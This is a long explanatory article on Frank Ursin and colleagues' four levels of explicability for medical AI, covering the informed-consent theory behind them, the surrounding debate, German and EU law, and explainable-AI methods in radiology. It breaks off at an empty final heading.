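# Frank Ursin's levels of explicability for medical AI and informed consent

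## Informed consent, opaque AI and the papers behind the framework

Doctors use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, for instance to look for cancer on a mammogram or for damage to the retina in people with diabetes. Most of these systems learn from large sets of labelled examples, and often nobody can say in detail why a system gave a particular result. This raises the ethical question of how much a patient must know about the AI to give valid consent. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*. They use "explicability" for everything that makes an AI system less opaque to the people it affects, and divide it into four levels: telling the patient that AI is in use (disclosure), how such systems work in general (intelligibility), how this system works (interpretability) and why it gave this result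 (explainability).

Frank Ursin, the first author, is a medical ethicist at Hannover Medical School. Ursin earned a doctorate in ancient history and worked at Ulm University before moving to Hannover in October 2021. In October 2025 the school awarded Ursin the habilitation, the German qualification for university teaching, for a thesis on informed consent and explicability in AI diagnostics.

### What consent requires, and where AI strains it

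Informed consent is a patient's voluntary and competent agreement to a procedure, based on information that the doctor has disclosed and the patient has understood. It became dominant in medicine only in the twentieth century, when it replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats it chiefly as a requirement of legitimacy. A substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is impermissible without that person's consent, even if physicians recommend it and the patient would benefit. Philosophers defend this requirement on several grounds, including that it protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors and that people are entitled to govern their own lives.

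Ursin and colleagues take five elements of consent from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The doctor has to disclose the relevant information (disclosure), and the patient has to understand it (comprehension). The patient also needs the mental capacity to decide (competence), must be free from control by others (voluntariness), and has to agree (consent). Disclosure and comprehension have different purposes. Disclosure prevents others from gaining illegitimate control over the decision, for instance by withholding facts. Comprehension ensures that the patient is agreeing to this procedure and not to something else.

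In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) point out that requiring full disclosure and complete understanding would make consent impossible to obtain, while accepting a mere signature would make it meaningless. They instead propose a standard of "material" information, meaning what a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to choose among the alternatives. They also cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected informed consent with the patient giving permission. Most seemed to think of it as explaining the condition and the treatment plan. With AI, a doctor who equates consent with disclosure could recite a page of facts about an algorithm and leave the patient no better able to decide.

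Ursin and colleagues think AI makes disclosure and comprehension harder but leaves competence, voluntariness and the consent itself much as they are in ordinary care. Doctors may not know, and so cannot disclose, why a system flagged an image, or even that the hospital's image-viewing software contains AI. Patients often have a poor understanding of what doctors tell them even about conventional procedures. AI also differs in kind from older equipment such as a conventional scanner, which produces a picture for the doctor to interpret. An AI system supplies its own interpretation, which then influences the doctor's.

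### Where "explicability" comes from

The term "explicability" came into AI ethics from *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), a proposal about society at large rather than medicine. *AI4People* compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, from bodies such as the Partnership on AI and a committee of the British House of Lords. Most of them fitted under the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting people's own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). All six sets also included, in varying terms, the idea that people should be able to understand the decisions of AI systems and hold someone to account for them. The four principles did not cover this, so Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, explicability, which combines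 intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

Floridi and Cowls (2019) argue in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that the fifth principle, explicability, makes the other four achievable. People must understand what AI is doing to know whether it is doing good or harm. They must know how it would act in their place to decide sensibly what to delegate to it. Justice also requires that someone be accountable for a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why it happened.

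Many organisations have adopted a principle of explicability, under names such as transparency or explainability. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, lists Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum among them. Ursin and colleagues keep the term "explicability" but change what it covers. In their scheme, accountability has no level of its own, and intelligibility covers only how AI works in general.

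### The 2021 checklist for diabetic eye screening

Ursin's earlier paper with Timmermann and colleagues, *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021), examines what new information patients need before an AI screening test, using a single product, IDx-DR, as its example. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can end in blindness unless an eye specialist sees the patient in time. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018, lets a general practice screen for it. A worker with minimal training photographs the retina, and software analyses the picture. Without requiring a physician to check the result, the software recommends a visit to a specialist if the disease is more than mild, or another screening in twelve months if it is not.

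They searched two databases in January 2021. The first search, for AI together with diabetic retinopathy, returned 537 records, of which they read 53 in full and kept four. Those four described how researchers had obtained consent, but none specified what patients had to be told. So they ran a broader search for "informed consent" together with "artificial intelligence". This returned 60 records, of which they read 24 in full and kept 11. From these they drew eight items, counting an item as new only if it followed from the use of AI rather than from the eye examination itself.

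| What to tell the patient | Element of consent | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system works without a physician's oversight | Disclosure | Openness respects the patient's autonomy and values |
| Cyber-attack is a risk | Disclosure | The technology brings new risks |
| Algorithmic bias is a risk | Disclosure | As above |
| The result may be a false positive or a false negative | Disclosure | As above |
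| Whether and how the patient's data will serve other purposes | Disclosure | Privacy, security and ownership of data |
| What data go in and what comes out | Comprehension | Doctors can describe at least the two ends of a black box |
| How the system learned from examples to produce its output | Comprehension | Patients have a right to know how a decision arises when no physician meaningfully intervenes |
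| The patient may have a second opinion from a physician | Voluntariness | Patients may ask for alternatives as well as refuse |

The list collects other authors' arguments and does not show what patients want to know or can understand. Some items have little support, since all three risk items come from one article and the item on data comes from another. Ursin and colleagues do take a firm position on the most disputed item, arguing that saying nothing about the AI may amount to deceit even if the law permits it.

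Some items are much easier to act on than others. Doctors can give patients figures for wrong results. IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87.2 percent (the share of people with the disease whom it catches) and a specificity of 90.7 percent (the share of people without it whom it correctly clears). Bias is harder to convey, and the paper itself seems to get it wrong. It describes the system as trained on a diverse group of 819 people, but its reference for the number is the trial that tested the system, so the 819 were probably test participants. A busy general practitioner could make the same mistake. Offering a second opinion is also awkward, as noted in the paper, because it means a referral to an eye specialist, and the device exists largely to spare patients that wait. It is also hard to answer a patient who asks the reason for a result. A radiologist can point to a patch on an X-ray and explain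 what is wrong with it, but according to the paper, a doctor cannot explain an IDx-DR result in this way.

Four months later, Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) defended IDx-DR against parts of this description in a commentary with the same title. Michael Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, and is its executive chairman and a shareholder. Chris Tava also holds shares. The three agreed that bias is a serious problem, and they did not go through the eight items one by one.

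Abramoff and colleagues first correct the description of IDx-DR as "AI-aided". They say it is fully autonomous and that the company therefore assumes liability for its performance. Ursin and colleagues had written that physicians in the EU remain responsible for the diagnosis because European data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions. Abramoff and colleagues reply that the system is certified in Europe for autonomous use and complies with the relevant article of that law. A patient might well want to know who is responsible for a missed diagnosis, but the eight items do not include this.

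Second, Abramoff and colleagues dispute the checklist's premise by denying that IDx-DR is a black box. They say its designers built it around biomarkers, which are known signs of the disease, instead of letting an algorithm find its own patterns. If so, the contrast with the radiologist is weaker than Ursin and colleagues suggested. But the commentary does not claim that the doctor or the patient sees which signs the system found in a given eye. It describes an "AI facts label" that comes with the result and covers the algorithms used, their accuracy and the evidence for them. This information is about the system in general, so it does not answer the patient's question, "why me?"

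Ursin and colleagues take a stronger position on consent than Abramoff and colleagues, holding that doctors owe it to patients to tell them about the AI. Abramoff and colleagues accept that notifying patients "should be considered", and say that the company trains operators and physicians in how to discuss the AI.

### Do the four principles already cover it?

The checklist left open what kind of duty explicability is. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, took up Floridi's proposal and asked whether medicine needs a fifth principle. They chose radiology because medical AI was most advanced there, with over 80 cleared algorithms in the United States alone. From the 97 results of a database search in October 2020, they selected seven white papers and statements by professional associations, published between 2018 and 2020.

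All seven called for radiologists or radiographers to understand the AI they use, and gave the opacity of the technology as a reason. Some used "transparency" to mean that developers should declare their financial interests, others to mean that patients should agree to the use of their data for training. The French radiologists went furthest, arguing that nobody should use an algorithm, even for a second opinion, if a physician cannot explain its result to the patient. The European Society of Radiology adapted Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. None of the seven cited a five-principle framework.

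The associations want explicability because it helps prevent harm from errors, which non-maleficence already requires, and because doctors must inform patients, which follows from respect for autonomy. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger add an argument from justice: a patient who loses access to care because of a decision has a claim to hear the grounds for it, and to have doubts cleared up as fully as other patients do. A patient's wish to understand an untreatable condition also falls under autonomy, even though no decision depends on the answer. If the four principles already cover all these demands, a fifth adds nothing. Each extra principle also dilutes the others and makes conflicts between them harder to follow. Public health ethics already has a list of seven principles, and nuclear medicine has a list of sixteen for AI alone. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger still find the word "explicability"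 useful as a reminder that communicating with patients takes more than handing over information.

Seven documents can show how radiologists' associations talk about AI, but they cannot establish whether four principles are enough. The conclusion that four are enough rests on the conceptual steps in the argument, which Adams (2023) disputes in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*.

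Jonathan Adams, of the University of Oslo, calls the position "reductionist" and argues that it rests on a weak assumption about what a principle is. Critics of the fifth principle assume that a moral principle must be a norm of the most general kind, concerned with final ends. They conclude that explicability doesn't qualify because it always serves some other principle. Adams replies that Beauchamp and Childress originally placed their four principles at a middle level, between general norms and practice. People who disagreed about moral theory could all accept the principles as roughly right and use them to get from theory to decisions about patients. Explicability can play the same role. Adams argues that, on any plausible moral theory, professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for the results, and using a tool one knows one cannot understand is reckless.

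Adams illustrates this with a well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because those in its training data had survived more often, but they had survived because hospitals treated them especially aggressively. Anyone who knows about lungs can spot and correct that flaw; the deeper worry is how many others remain hidden. Adams cites as a precedent the "mutuality principle" that the bioethicist Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005, under which people should act so that the basic moral values enhance one another instead of conflicting. This principle is about the other four principles, but DeMarco holds that it can't be derived from them, and Adams wants explicability to have the same standing.

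The precedent is weaker support than Adams needs. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger claim that explicability *is* derivable from the four principles, and they could easily derive from non-maleficence the duty not to use tools one does not understand. Adams shows that a subordinate, enabling norm may count as a principle, but does less to establish that the four principles leave a gap for it to fill.

Adams also anticipates a charge of double standards. Doctors often cannot give the real reasons for their own judgements, and the philosopher Alex John London, who defends the use of accurate black boxes in medicine, argues that the opacity of machine learning is not radically different. If explicability is a principle, then either ordinary clinical practice violates it every day or it applies only to machines. Adams answers that the two kinds of opacity differ. A clinician's hunches come from training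 and absorbed professional norms, which other people can examine even when the clinician cannot put the reasons into words. Adams sees no need for the explanation to come from the decision-maker. An AI system has no comparable background of socially tested norms, although humans choose its features and label its data.

The norms of a profession explain patterns better than single cases. They may explain why radiologists tend to over-call a certain kind of shadow, and may help to correct an injustice in how radiologists treat a group of patients. They explain much less well why one radiologist called a particular patient's shadow malignant, which is the kind of question the fourth level, explainability, addresses.

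The debate over the fifth principle continues, and *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) maintains that healthcare AI requires such a principle. The four levels depend little on the outcome. Ursin and colleagues side with the reductionists in 2023, but they derive the levels from the requirements of consent and the different ways AI can be opaque, so a defender of the fifth principle could adopt them unchanged.

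The dispute does affect whether a hospital may use a system that nobody can explain. On the five-principle view, as Adams presents it, doctors ought to use AI only if it is explicable, and that condition applies before any patient is asked to consent. If explicability merely serves the other four principles, an opaque system is objectionable only so far as it endangers patients, undermines their choices or treats them unfairly. Even so, the two views differ little, since Adams ranks explicability below the other four principles. The radiology paper concluded that opaque systems have no place in the clinic without "a certain degree of explicability", and left the degree to further research.

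## The four levels and what doctors owe patients at each

Ursin and colleagues wrote the 2023 paper to mediate between those who want medical AI whose reasoning doctors can follow and those, including London, who care more about accurate results than about explanations. They argue that explanation can be partial, because a patient can lack several separate pieces of knowledge about an AI system and a doctor can supply some of them without the rest.

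### Four kinds of opacity

The levels combine two earlier accounts of opacity. Burrell (2016) identified three causes: companies keep their systems secret, most people cannot read code, and large models work in ways that even their programmers struggle to follow. Ferretti, Schneider and Blasimme (2018) started from the rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and identified four things a patient may not know. Ursin and colleagues match each with a level of explicability and a duty.

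| What the patient does not know | Level | Guiding question | Information | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That AI is in use (lack of disclosure) | Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | The fact of its use | Not to deceive |
| How AI works at all (general epistemic opacity) | Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | Inputs, outputs, learning from examples, general risks and benefits | To communicate general risks |
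| How this system works (specific epistemic opacity) | Interpretability | How does this specific system work? | Training data, possible outputs, accuracy, limits | To identify risks to individuals and groups |
| Why it gave this result (explanatory opacity) | Explainability | Why did it reach this decision about this patient? | The reasons for the single result | To be ready to challenge or defend the decision |

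Some earlier schemes had only two levels, one for systems in general and one for the single prediction. The extra split between AI in general and the particular system is useful because a patient may be satisfied to hear that AI can recognise diseases in medical images, but still not know that a particular system, such as IDx-DR, checks for only one disease. That patient could easily take a clear result to mean that the whole eye is healthy.

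The causes fit the levels less well. In their overview, Ursin and colleagues trace lack of disclosure to corporate or state secrecy and propose opening the code to scrutiny. But their own examples are a doctor who does not realise that AI is involved and a doctor who keeps quiet for fear of alarming the patient, and source code would help neither of them. The levels still hold, because they depend on what the patient does not know, regardless of whose fault that is.

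### The argument for each duty

At the disclosure level, Ursin and colleagues begin with the patient who asks whether AI was used. A doctor who denies it lies about where the reasons for a medical decision came from, and one who pretends that the decision came "only through human wit" also deceives the patient. Doctors also should not withhold what patients probably want to know, which may well include the use of a technology that is not yet standard.

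The first of these arguments is the strongest, but it covers only patients who ask. Silence deceives patients only if they assume that a human alone read the image. The appeal to what patients want needs evidence that the paper doesn't offer, and it will weaken as AI becomes routine. Much depends on these premises, because disclosure is the only level that Ursin and colleagues require in every case.

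Intelligibility covers the parts of a model and how it learns from training data. Ursin and colleagues argue that patients need this general introduction before consenting, just as they would for a conventional device they had never encountered. The doctor should mention benefits such as high accuracy, faster work and possibly cheaper care, and risks such as biased training data and automation bias (the human tendency to favour a machine's decision). Ursin and colleagues think this explanation may be enough when the doctor sees nothing that puts the patient at high risk.

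Doctors' duties become more specific at the level of interpretability. In January 2023 the American College of Radiology listed 209 commercially available AI systems for radiology, and Ursin and colleagues ask why a doctor should use one rather than another. A system that recognises only fifteen diseases will miss any others, and one trained only on data from white men will do worse on a diverse population. Doctors therefore have to find out for which groups and conditions a system is inaccurate, and warn the patients concerned.

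Drawing on Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, among others, Ursin and colleagues also list the information patients need to contest an AI-assisted diagnosis. The list covers the source of the patient's data, the model's training, testing and accuracy, and the division of labour between human and machine. It also includes the statement that physicians are responsible for the final diagnosis. This fills a gap in the 2021 checklist, although the makers of IDx-DR would object to the wording.

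Explainability is the hardest level to provide. Explaining why a system diagnosed one condition requires explaining why it did not diagnose others, much as a doctor weighs rival diagnoses. Ursin and colleagues argue that doctors need such explanations because the output supports or contradicts their own judgement, and they may have to justify to colleagues why they followed or ignored it. Patients want to understand their condition, perhaps to change how they live or to stick to a treatment, and often they are simply curious.

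### What German and European law requires

Ursin and colleagues base doctors' duties on the German Civil Code. Under section 630c(2), doctors must explain comprehensibly everything essential to the treatment, including the diagnosis, the expected course of the illness and the therapy. Section 630e(1) adds the nature, extent, consequences and risks of a procedure, its urgency, its prospects of success and the alternatives. In discussing the individual levels, however, they cite 630c(2) for risks and prospects of success, which they themselves place under 630e(1).

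None of the duties they list is specific to AI, so getting from the Code to the four levels takes interpretation. That step is most plausible for interpretability, since a doctor can hardly describe a test's prospects of success without knowing how accurate it is. It is less obvious that software changes the "nature" of the procedure when it helps a radiologist read an ordinary X-ray. Ursin and colleagues would answer that the software adds its own interpretation. They also hold that doctors owe patients more detail when a system is new and lacks clinical studies than when it is an approved medical device.

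The paper's account of European law is now out of date. In 2023 Ursin and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no binding "right to explanation", because the right appears only in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that this requirement does entitle people to an explanation (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press release on case C-203/22).

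The case arose outside medicine, when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. That would explain a single case, so it belongs to the fourth level. A firm that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

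The ruling probably does little for most radiology patients. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that it applies to automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A diagnosis made by a radiologist who examines the image seems to fall outside it. The fully autonomous IDx-DR is more likely to be covered. The ruling also concerns the right of access, which patients must invoke, so it does not settle what a doctor must volunteer before they consent.

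The EU's AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role AI played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a person made the decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. But it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which are for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A doctor's reliance on AI is therefore not enough by itself to give a patient this right.

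Medical devices become high-risk by another route, Article 6(1). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the European Commission's guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it. A radiology system of this kind must meet the Act's safety requirements, but Article 86 gives its patients no right to an explanation. Emergency triage is an exception because Annex III includes systems that set priorities among emergency patients. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that these systems may also be medical devices under the Commission's draft guidance.

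The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. According to the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The law firm Reed Smith confirms that medical devices remain in the second group. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it already applies. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right in practice until December 2027.

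The Act, like the paper, gives doctors a stronger claim to an explanation than it gives patients. Its rules for medical devices, due in 2028, require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and understand its limits.

### Choosing a level

Most consultations are too short to cover all four levels, and many patients would not want them all. Ursin and colleagues give doctors two rules for deciding how much to explain.

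The first rule is to follow the patient's needs and wishes. Respect for autonomy supports both a right to know and a right not to know, but patients have to actively exercise the right not to know. The doctor should therefore ask how much they want to hear, which means at least telling them that AI is involved. A software engineer who knows little medicine might skip the general introduction, ask about the specific system out of curiosity and not care about the reasons for its result. A retired nurse with no interest in computers might want only the reasons for the result.

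The second rule, which Ursin and colleagues adapt from Funer (2022), is that doctors should provide more levels for decisions of greater scope. They measure scope by how invasive the treatment is, whether it can be reversed and how much it might reduce the patient's quality of life. The German abstract adds that doctors should offer these levels on their own initiative. This helps to reconcile the two rules, because doctors can base what they offer on the stakes and still let the patient decide how much to accept.

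The rules still conflict with German law on one point. Ursin and colleagues note that the Civil Code releases doctors from informing a patient who explicitly refuses information, yet their framework requires disclosure every time. A patient who says "just do what you think best, I don't want to hear about it" has arguably waived disclosure too, and Ursin and colleagues do not say whether the doctor should mention the AI anyway.

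### Lung cancer and age estimation

Ursin and colleagues illustrate the second rule with two cases. In the first, an AI system finds lung cancer on an X-ray. The highest level is appropriate because the likely treatment, surgery or chemotherapy, is invasive, irreversible and affects quality of life. In the second, a system estimates a person's age from X-rays. Ursin and colleagues consider the lowest level sufficient because the test is neither invasive nor irreversible and does not affect quality of life.

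They do not script the conversations, but what a doctor might say at each level is easy to imagine.

| Level | Lung cancer | Age estimation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | "A computer program also examined your X-ray." | "A computer program will estimate your age from an X-ray of your hand." |
| Intelligibility | "Such programs learn from thousands of labelled images. They make mistakes, and doctors can trust them too much." | "It learned from X-rays of people whose age was known. It can be wrong." |
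| Interpretability | "This one looks only for lung tumours. It misses some, and it learned from few patients with scarred lungs like yours." | "It gives an age with a margin of error of many months, and it learned mostly from children in another country." |
| Explainability | "It reacted to this shadow. The radiologist finds the shadow suspicious too, but an old infection can look similar." | "It put you above eighteen mainly because these growth zones in the bone have closed." |

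By the paper's reasoning, the person in the second case needs to hear only the first of these four remarks. That is hard to accept if the person is a young asylum seeker who will be treated as a child or an adult depending on the result. The X-ray is no more invasive than before, but the result could contribute to a deportation. Two of the three criteria now call for more explanation, because deportation would affect the person's quality of life and may be impossible to reverse.

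Ursin and colleagues apply the criteria inconsistently. For lung cancer they assess the treatment that follows the result, but for age estimation they assess the test itself. If they assessed the test in both cases, both would be at the lowest level, because a chest X-ray is no more invasive than an X-ray of the hand. Assessing the consequences in both cases gives a more sensible result, but then no type of test has a fixed level. Estimating age for an asylum decision would require much more explanation than estimating it for a research project.

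The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI that assesses evidence in asylum cases as high-risk in principle, because errors, bias or opacity can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. The examples don't include age estimation, but they do include a system that infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech, which seems closely comparable. If the comparison holds, Article 86 would give the asylum seeker, but not the lung cancer patient, a right to an explanation, which is the reverse of the paper's ranking.

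Judging by consequences is difficult because nobody knows them in advance. Before the program analyses the chest X-ray, the doctor cannot know whether it will find cancer, and there is no result to explain. Explainability therefore cannot be part of consent to the use of the AI, but it can inform consent to what comes next, such as a biopsy or an operation. Ursin and colleagues do not separate these two consents. They ask whether AI "was" used in one place and write of its "intended use" in another. The criteria also barely cover a false all-clear, which leads to no invasive treatment but lets a missed cancer keep growing.

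### Tensions inside the framework

According to Ursin and colleagues, doctors are not obliged to provide intelligibility, interpretability and explainability in every case. But when discussing interpretability, the third level, they write that doctors must inform affected patients of the risks they have identified, and that the range of possible outputs "must be disclosed". The duty to warn is consistent with the general statement because it applies only when a risk has been identified. The duty to disclose the possible outputs has no such condition, so it makes part of interpretability compulsory.

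Doctors must sometimes know more about a system than they tell the patient. Ursin and colleagues want doctors to be able to offer all the levels, and a doctor cannot warn a patient about a weakness without having looked for it. Doctors must therefore always study the system, even if the conversation stops at disclosure. If a patient has declined further details but belongs to a group for whom the system works badly, the duty to warn conflicts with the patient's wishes. The doctor should probably say that a specific limitation affects this patient and ask again, since the patient did not know this when declining.

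Ursin and colleagues also call the levels "consecutive steps of escalation", but they let patients choose almost any combination. Only disclosure has to come first, because patients cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. Some combinations are risky. For example, a patient who sees a suspicious shadow highlighted on the X-ray, but does not know how often the system raises false alarms, may trust the result more than the evidence warrants. For high-stakes decisions, there is a good case for including error rates in any explanation of a result.

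The case for owing patients the fourth level is the weakest of the four. Doctors' duty at this level is to be ready to defend or challenge a decision, mainly among professionals, and Ursin and colleagues describe the patient's interest as mostly curiosity. They place the information patients need to contest a diagnosis under interpretability, so it is unclear why a lung cancer patient should also be offered the reasons for the individual result. One could argue that a patient who learns that those reasons are weak may ask for a second opinion before agreeing to surgery. They give high stakes as the reason but do not explain this link.

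Ursin and colleagues also limit how much detail patients can expect. Beyond a certain point, further explanation is supererogatory, meaning good but not required, and spending too long on one patient may wrong others who are waiting. They do not say where that point lies, so a busy clinic could place it just after disclosure. They expect the objection that their demands are unrealistic, and reply that medicine should re-examine its established practices instead of lowering its standards for AI. Their example is dermatology, where image collections contain too few pictures of darker skin and the standard classification of skin types captures variation in darker skin poorly. Patients would benefit from hearing about such gaps whether or not a computer is involved, but doctors would then have more to explain in the same amount of time.

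## What explanation methods can deliver at each level

A doctor needs no special technology to disclose that AI is in use. For the other three levels, Ursin and colleagues turn to explainable AI (XAI), technical methods meant to make AI systems understandable to people. They select five families of methods suited to images and mark which levels each can serve. One family consists of models simple enough to follow directly. The others mostly help people understand deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple computing units called neurons. Many of these methods give post hoc explanations, which come from a separate analysis of an already trained model.

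### A model simple enough to follow

The paper's example of a simple model is K-nearest neighbour. It stores every training image with its diagnosis. Given a new image, it finds the K most similar stored images and gives it the diagnosis of the majority.

Suppose such a program reduces each scan to two measurements, the width of a shadow in millimetres and the raggedness of its edge on a scale from 0 to 10. A new patient's shadow is 12 millimetres wide and scores 7 for raggedness. With K set to 5, the program finds the five scans with the closest measurements.

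| Stored scan | Width | Raggedness | Distance from the new scan | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 6 | 1 | No cancer |
| B | 14 | 7 | 2 | Cancer |
| C | 12 | 10 | 3 | Cancer |
| D | 16 | 7 | 4 | Cancer |
| E | 9 | 3 | 5 | Cancer |

The distance between two scans is the length of the straight line between them on a graph. Scan E differs by 3 in width and 4 in raggedness, so its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Four of the five scans show cancer, so the program's answer is cancer.

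The doctor can use this one model to answer the questions at all three levels. For intelligibility, the doctor can say that the program compares new scans with old ones whose diagnosis is known. For interpretability, the doctor can show which scans the program stores, how it measures similarity and that it has only two possible outputs. For explainability, the doctor can put the five neighbours on the screen and point out that four of them show cancer.

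Even this explanation has gaps. Four cancers among the five neighbours does not mean an 80 percent chance of cancer, because cancer may be far more common in the stored collection than among the clinic's patients. The result also depends on K, and with K set to 1 the program would have returned "no cancer" because scan A is the closest. The neighbours also don't show how often the program is wrong. Finding that out requires testing on new patients, as it does for every other method in the paper. Much of what Ursin and colleagues want patients to hear at the level of interpretability, such as accuracy and the character of the training data, therefore comes from testing and documentation, which XAI cannot replace.

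### Four ways to question a neural network

Feature visualization generates an image that activates a chosen neuron or layer as strongly as possible. Some neurons respond to edges and others to certain textures, so these images give an idea of what the parts of the network do.

Prototypes are representative images from the training data. Running the network on a few of them gives an overview of its behaviour. To explain a single result, the doctor can take the prototypes that receive the same classification as the patient's image and show the one closest to it.

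Counterfactuals show what would have to change for the result to change. For images, this usually means finding the regions that alter the classification when greyed out.

Feature attribution gives each region of an image a value for how strongly it counts for or against the result. LIME, one such method, hides different parts of the image many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP averages what a region contributes over every order in which the regions could be revealed. Suppose a network puts the probability of cancer at 10 percent with regions A and B both hidden, 50 percent with only A visible, 20 percent with only B visible and 90 percent with both visible. Region A adds 40 percentage points if it is revealed first and 70 if it is revealed second, so its value is 55. Region B adds 10 or 40, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full rise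 of 80 points. Saliency maps show feature attribution as a picture, highlighting the regions that most influenced the network. A common way to make one is to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score.

Ursin and colleagues base their ratings of the five families on a classification in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani and colleagues, 2022), but the two sets of ratings differ in several places.

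| Family | Levels according to Ursin and colleagues | Levels according to Graziani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently interpretable models | Intelligibility, interpretability, explainability | The same |
| Feature visualization | Intelligibility, interpretability, explainability | Interpretability |
| Prototypes | Interpretability, explainability | Interpretability |
| Counterfactuals | Explainability | Explainability |
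| Feature attribution | Explainability | Explainability; for LIME and saliency maps also intelligibility |

The table's entry for feature visualization is probably a mistake. Ursin and colleagues write in the text that the method does not explain why a network classified a specific image as cancer, though explainability requires this. Their source supports the text, not the table. For prototypes, they do give a reason for going beyond the source, which is that the closest prototype can serve as an explanation. But a prototype may resemble the patient's scan in ways that had no influence on the network's classification.

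The ratings for intelligibility are hard to transfer because Graziani and colleagues call a system intelligible if it is itself understandable, whereas Ursin and colleagues use the term for a general understanding of AI. A patient learns very little about how AI works from a saliency map of their own lung.

### Sharper maps and written reports

Ursin and colleagues discuss two applications in radiology. The first addresses the risk that greying out part of a mammogram changes a network's answer simply because the network was never trained on images with grey patches. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) instead fill the region with plausible healthy tissue, a technique called inpainting. One network scores mammograms for masses and another generates the healthy tissue. A search then adjusts the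 region over 100 steps, favouring regions that greatly lower the first network's score for a mass and penalising those that are large or ragged.

On 334 test scans with masses, the resulting maps covered about 2 percent of the breast, compared with 10 to 50 percent for two older methods. They were also closer to the masses that experts had marked, but the average distance between the centre of the map and the centre of the mass was still 137 pixels, in images of 576 by 448 pixels. The maps are sharp partly because Major and colleagues added penalties on their size and shape. Without these penalties, the maps became scattered and noisy.

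Another of their results raises doubts about what the network was using. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random scan with a mass higher than a random healthy one, where guessing would give 0.5. Painting over mass tissue lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.83. Either the painting left traces of the masses, or the network relied heavily on something else. In the second case, a map that highlights the mass would leave out most of the explanation.

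In the other application, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018, *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*) added written descriptions to a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. They trained a second model to turn the network's internal image features into a sentence about the fracture's location and character. Ursin and colleagues write that the sentences outperformed the original radiology reports, but this is true only for character. A radiologist who reviewed 200 fractures found that the sentences described character appropriately in 98 percent of cases, against 78 percent for the original reports, and location in 90 percent, against 99 percent.

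Doctors then rated the explanations from 1 to 10. Saliency maps alone scored 4.4 on average, sentences alone 7.0 and both together 8.8. Ursin and colleagues conclude that XAI should not only be visual. The ratings come from only five doctors and 30 cases. Every case was a real fracture, so the ratings don't show whether a good explanation could lead doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis.

High ratings also do not show that a sentence describes what the network based its prediction on. The second model learned to reproduce descriptions based on a radiologist's labels, so it would be rewarded for describing the fracture even if the first network had relied on something else. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) shows that this can happen. It examined a different hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.78. On images matched for patient characteristics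 and for how the hospital had taken them, the AUC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. The model had mostly been relying on things like the type of scanner. Gale and colleagues acknowledge such a gap only for human doctors, whose descriptions may not reflect how they reached a decision but are the kind of explanation that other clinicians expect and accept.

### Are the explanations true to the model?

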